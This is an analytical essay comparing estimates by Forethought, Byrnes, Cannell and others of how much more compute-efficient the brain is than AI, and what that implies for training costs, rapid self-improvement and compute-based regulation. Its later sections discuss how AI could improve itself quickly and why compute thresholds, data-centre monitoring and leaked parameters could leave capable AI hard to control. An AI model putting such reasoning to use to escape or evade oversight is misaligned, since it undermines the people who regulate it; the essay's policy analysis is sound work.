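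Forecasts like this have been badly wrong before. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell extrapolated from GPT models and concluded that roughly matching humans on benchmarks would take slightly more than 1e14 parameters and 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person encounters. He estimated that a person encounters 10 billion words, so training would take roughly 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP, close to what Forethought assumes. R1 matched experts on exam questions with over 2,000 times less compute than the bottom of that range. AI research is harder than exams, but a similar error could mean that 1e28 FLOP is far too high.

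### The room above the brain

The figure people usually quote from the March note is 12 orders of magnitude, not five. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for improvements beyond the brain, which gives 9 to 15 in total, and takes the midpoint. Only the first five are the brain's advantage over AI. The rest is an estimate of how much better than the brain a learner could be, and it comes from this list by Davidson and Houlden:

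| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the physical constraints on brains | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending what makes some people cleverer | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
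| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low values gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high values give 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 because some items may overlap. They interpret the total as extra ability from a fixed training budget, so it does not mean that a human-level system could be trained with a trillion times less compute.

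The largest item relies on the Chinchilla law. Forethought gives the brain 1e14 parameters and 1e9 pieces of data, one a second for 30 years. By the law, a better balance of size and data would reach the same loss with about 30,000 times less compute. With the corrected constants, the figure is about 50,000, but the better-balanced network would have only about 290 million parameters and learn from about 7 billion tokens. Developers have trained many networks of that size, and none is close to a person in general ability. The law therefore greatly underestimates what a brain learns from its data, and we can't use it to calculate how much the brain would gain from more data.

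Byrnes has a related doubt. At 20 pieces of data per synapse and one piece a second, a brain would need about 60 million years of experience to reach the Chinchilla balance. If people were that short of data, we would expect them to keep improving throughout their lives. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he says this seems hard to reconcile with how people's skills level off, though other effects of ageing make the evidence unclear.

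The other items multiply to between about 700 and 900 million. These are mostly guesses. Davidson and Houlden say the distance to the limits is an especially uncertain part of their analysis, and that the gains from a better algorithm or from escaping the brain's physical constraints could exceed their upper values. They also found no historical precedent for such large gains. The biggest improvement they cite is a roughly hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

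### Byrnes's gaming GPU

Byrnes starts from the compute the brain uses to run instead of a forecast for AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for about three years after engineers learn how to build such a system. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, close to the 1e14 that Byrnes considers a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need.

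He extends the claim to training because raising an engineer to age 20 takes only about 20 times as much compute as a year of the engineer's work. If the same ratio holds for a brain-like AI, anyone who can run one can also train one.

Twenty years at 1e14 FLOP/s is about 6e22 FLOP, which would take a single card 24 years. A thousand cards could do it in nine days if the work divided perfectly between them. To train the system on one card in about three months, Byrnes would also need the hundredfold reduction in compute for not imitating cells, which he doesn't justify. The claim about running an AI on a gaming PC is therefore easier to defend than the claim about training one.

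On these figures, human-level training would take 8,000 times less compute than xAI used for Grok 4, or 800,000 times less with the discount. The ratio is a lower bound on the brain's advantage if Grok 4 is below human level at the chosen ability and Byrnes's estimate is right, but it isn't evidence for that estimate.

Byrnes lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Human-level AI would then be expensive when it arrives and could stay that way for years.

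### Cannell's efficient brain

Cannell's argument in *Brain Efficiency* is mostly about energy. He calculates that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit for a computer of its size. If so, building chips that match the brain will use up most of the improvement still possible in ordinary chips, and progress after that will be slower.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per synaptic event, too little for a synapse to compute reliably. Forethought also sees more room for energy efficiency gains than Cannell does, about six orders of magnitude for chips, because it counts only Landauer's minimum, while Cannell adds the energy needed to switch bits reliably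 and send them along wires.

But low energy use is not evidence of a better algorithm, so Cannell makes a separate argument about software. He points out that nervous systems have been evolving for about half a billion years, and that distant lineages have repeatedly evolved similar solutions. Human researchers have arrived at the same general solution, which he describes as approximate Bayesian inference (updating beliefs on evidence) by neural networks. He concludes that a radically better design is unlikely to turn up suddenly.

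This is a reasonable argument against the existence of algorithms thousands of times better than the brain's, but a much weaker argument that AI has already caught up with the brain. Two neural networks can both learn by approximate inference and still need very different amounts of compute. Cannell expected human-level training to take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used five times the top of that range and AI still falls short of people at some tasks.

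Cannell also estimates that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, about 1,000 graphics chips could train a brain-sized model in a month or less for about $1 million. An efficient brain limits how far AI can go beyond human level, but by this estimate it does not mean human-level AI has to be expensive. Cannell is closer to Byrnes on that point than their disagreement about memory suggests.

The LessWrong post on sample efficiency is more sceptical that human-level AI will need little compute. Its author expects that closing the data gap will mostly take more computation, and finds no sign of methods that would reduce both data and compute by orders of magnitude. The post's best example is training first on artificial patterns, which made later training up to 1.6 times as fast. This is evidence against a huge saving from the next few refinements of current methods, but weaker evidence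 against Byrnes's view that the saving will come from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet.

### How far software alone could speed up progress

If the brain's algorithms are much better than current AI's, AI could improve a lot without new chips. If AI could automate AI research, it might make those improvements quickly. Forethought simulates this for a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the company's supply of chips stays the same.

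The simulation depends mainly on three numbers. The first is the initial speed-up in software progress, a factor of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The second, r, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden put its median at 1.2. The third is the distance to the limits, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They treat each order of magnitude as one year of recent AI progress, because improvements in chips and software have together raised effective compute about tenfold a year.

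They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These are years of progress from all causes. They assume that half of recent progress came from software, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements.

The brain's advantage accounts for only part of the distance to the limits of software. If Cannell is right that software can't improve much beyond the brain, the central estimate of a gap of four orders of magnitude would allow at most four years' worth of software progress. That much progress could still happen within a year, but ten years' worth could not. The acceleration would also end sooner. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so a median r of 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of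 the distance. Software would therefore improve only about fivefold before progress starts to slow, compared with about 70-fold if the limits were 11 orders of magnitude away.

Cannell argues that training time also limits how fast an AI can redesign itself, because it has to train each new version. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* calculates that a million high-end chips, more than he thought existed in 2023, would perform about 1e26 FLOP a day. If human-level training takes 1e26 FLOP and each further level takes ten times as much, those chips could not finish one more level in a week. If human-level training takes only 1e24 FLOP, they could finish perhaps three. There are far more chips now, but the same reasoning still rules out some of the fastest scenarios, in which AI goes far beyond people within hours or days. Training time is less of an obstacle over a year. When Forethought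 added retraining to its simulation, the results hardly changed, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

Byrnes expects a sudden jump for a different reason. He thinks a brain-like algorithm would look unimpressive until someone got the last pieces right, and that superintelligence would follow within two years of its first impressive results. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond it. The jump he describes doesn't require AI to automate research first. But the comparison gives only weak support for such a short interval, because board games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, and a system learning to run a company would have neither.

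The forecasts by Forethought and Byrnes are also about different events. Forethought's simulation assumes that software keeps improving along smooth trends, and Davidson and Houlden say they did not model a radically new approach. Evidence for a gap with the brain shows that better software is possible, but not whether developers will reach it through many small improvements or one large one.

### Whether human-level AI is near or far

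People draw opposite conclusions about timing from the same gap. Byrnes takes it as a sign that a much cheaper kind of AI is possible and that someone could discover it, perhaps with little warning. According to the LessWrong post, Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes it as a sign that AGI isn't close, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

The gap suggests sudden progress only if we assume that the missing algorithm is simple enough for people to find and would run well on existing chips. Byrnes argues that the algorithm is simple because the genome is small and the cortex is uniform. Those are reasons to think it has a short description, but a short algorithm could still take a century to find, just as mathematicians can take generations to find a one-page proof.

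Searching for a better algorithm has become cheaper. Cotra put the cost of a human lifetime's compute at about $10 million at 2019 prices. A participant in a discussion of Byrnes's view put 3e23 FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025, so 1e24 FLOP would cost about $700,000. Many more groups can now afford to test a new algorithm at the scale of a human lifetime, so if a simple one exists, somebody is more likely to find it soon. But each year of cheap experiments without a discovery is also some evidence that such an algorithm is hard to find or does not exist.

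The gap implies a delay only if current methods cannot make up for the missing algorithm with more compute and data. That assumption has already failed for several abilities. AI matched experts on exams and then beat them on hard mathematics problems without anyone showing that it learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought assumes the same will happen for AI research. Its estimate of four or five orders of magnitude describes how inefficient human-level AI will be when it arrives, not how long it will take to arrive. If 1e28 FLOP is enough and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the first such model could arrive within a couple of years despite a ten-thousandfold gap.

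The case for delay is stronger where extra data is hard to get or extra scale has not helped, as with lasting memory on the job or learning a physical skill from a few hours of practice. Anyone who thinks AI needs these abilities before it can do research, run companies or replace most workers has a reason to expect a longer wait. That reason no longer holds if AI can automate research without these abilities, because the automated researchers could then look for the missing algorithm themselves.

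### Whether limits on large training runs would keep their force

Governments can regulate AI by the size of its training runs, because large runs need many chips in one place and few companies can pay for them. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is capable enough to pose systemic risks, and gives its developer extra duties. A human-level model that took 1e28 FLOP to train would exceed that threshold by a factor of 1,000. A model that learned with a brain's lifetime compute would use only a tenth of the threshold amount, and Byrnes's figure of 6e22 FLOP is less than 1/150 of it.

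The threshold would become less effective even without a discovery about the brain. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a capability that first takes 1e28 FLOP will take 1e25 in a little over six years. At sixfold a year, this will happen in just under four years. A larger algorithmic advantage for the brain makes it more plausible that such progress can continue for that long. A law with a fixed threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models unless regulators lower the threshold or add other criteria.

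If Byrnes's figures are right, monitoring data centres would hardly help, because people already have suitable hardware at home. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 of the gaming cards by early 2023. Yudkowsky goes further, claiming that human-level AI might eventually run on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes does not debate this, because gaming PCs are already common enough to make such AI very hard to control.

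Cannell's 1,000 chips would be easier to notice. But thousands of companies and universities could afford a $1 million training run, so a rule aimed at a handful of leading laboratories would miss most of them. The LessWrong post's view is the most favourable to compute limits, because if better sample efficiency requires more computation, developers will still need large clusters even after they learn to use data as well as people do.

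Byrnes argues that large developers might not protect everyone else from dangerous AI, even if they had stronger systems because they ran the same algorithm on far more chips. His reason is that some dangers depend on what an AI can do in absolute terms. An AI able to design a pandemic is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere, and the owners of the better one might fail to stop it or might not try. He points out that governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though they have far more resources than the laboratories doing it.

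His view also affects an argument about timing. Some people want human-level AI to arrive before the world has built many more chips, so that a new algorithm can't spread at once to an enormous stock of hardware. If one gaming PC is enough for human-level AI, that stock already exists and hurrying gains nothing. The argument still has some weight if human-level AI needs 1e28 FLOP to train and a data centre to run.

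Limits on training runs can also fail after training is over. If an ordinary PC can run the finished model, the limits delay its spread only until someone copies the file. Byrnes expects the parameters of a powerful model to leak eventually, and retraining a leaked model for a new purpose takes far less compute than training one from scratch. He therefore suspects that training compute matters less than it seems.
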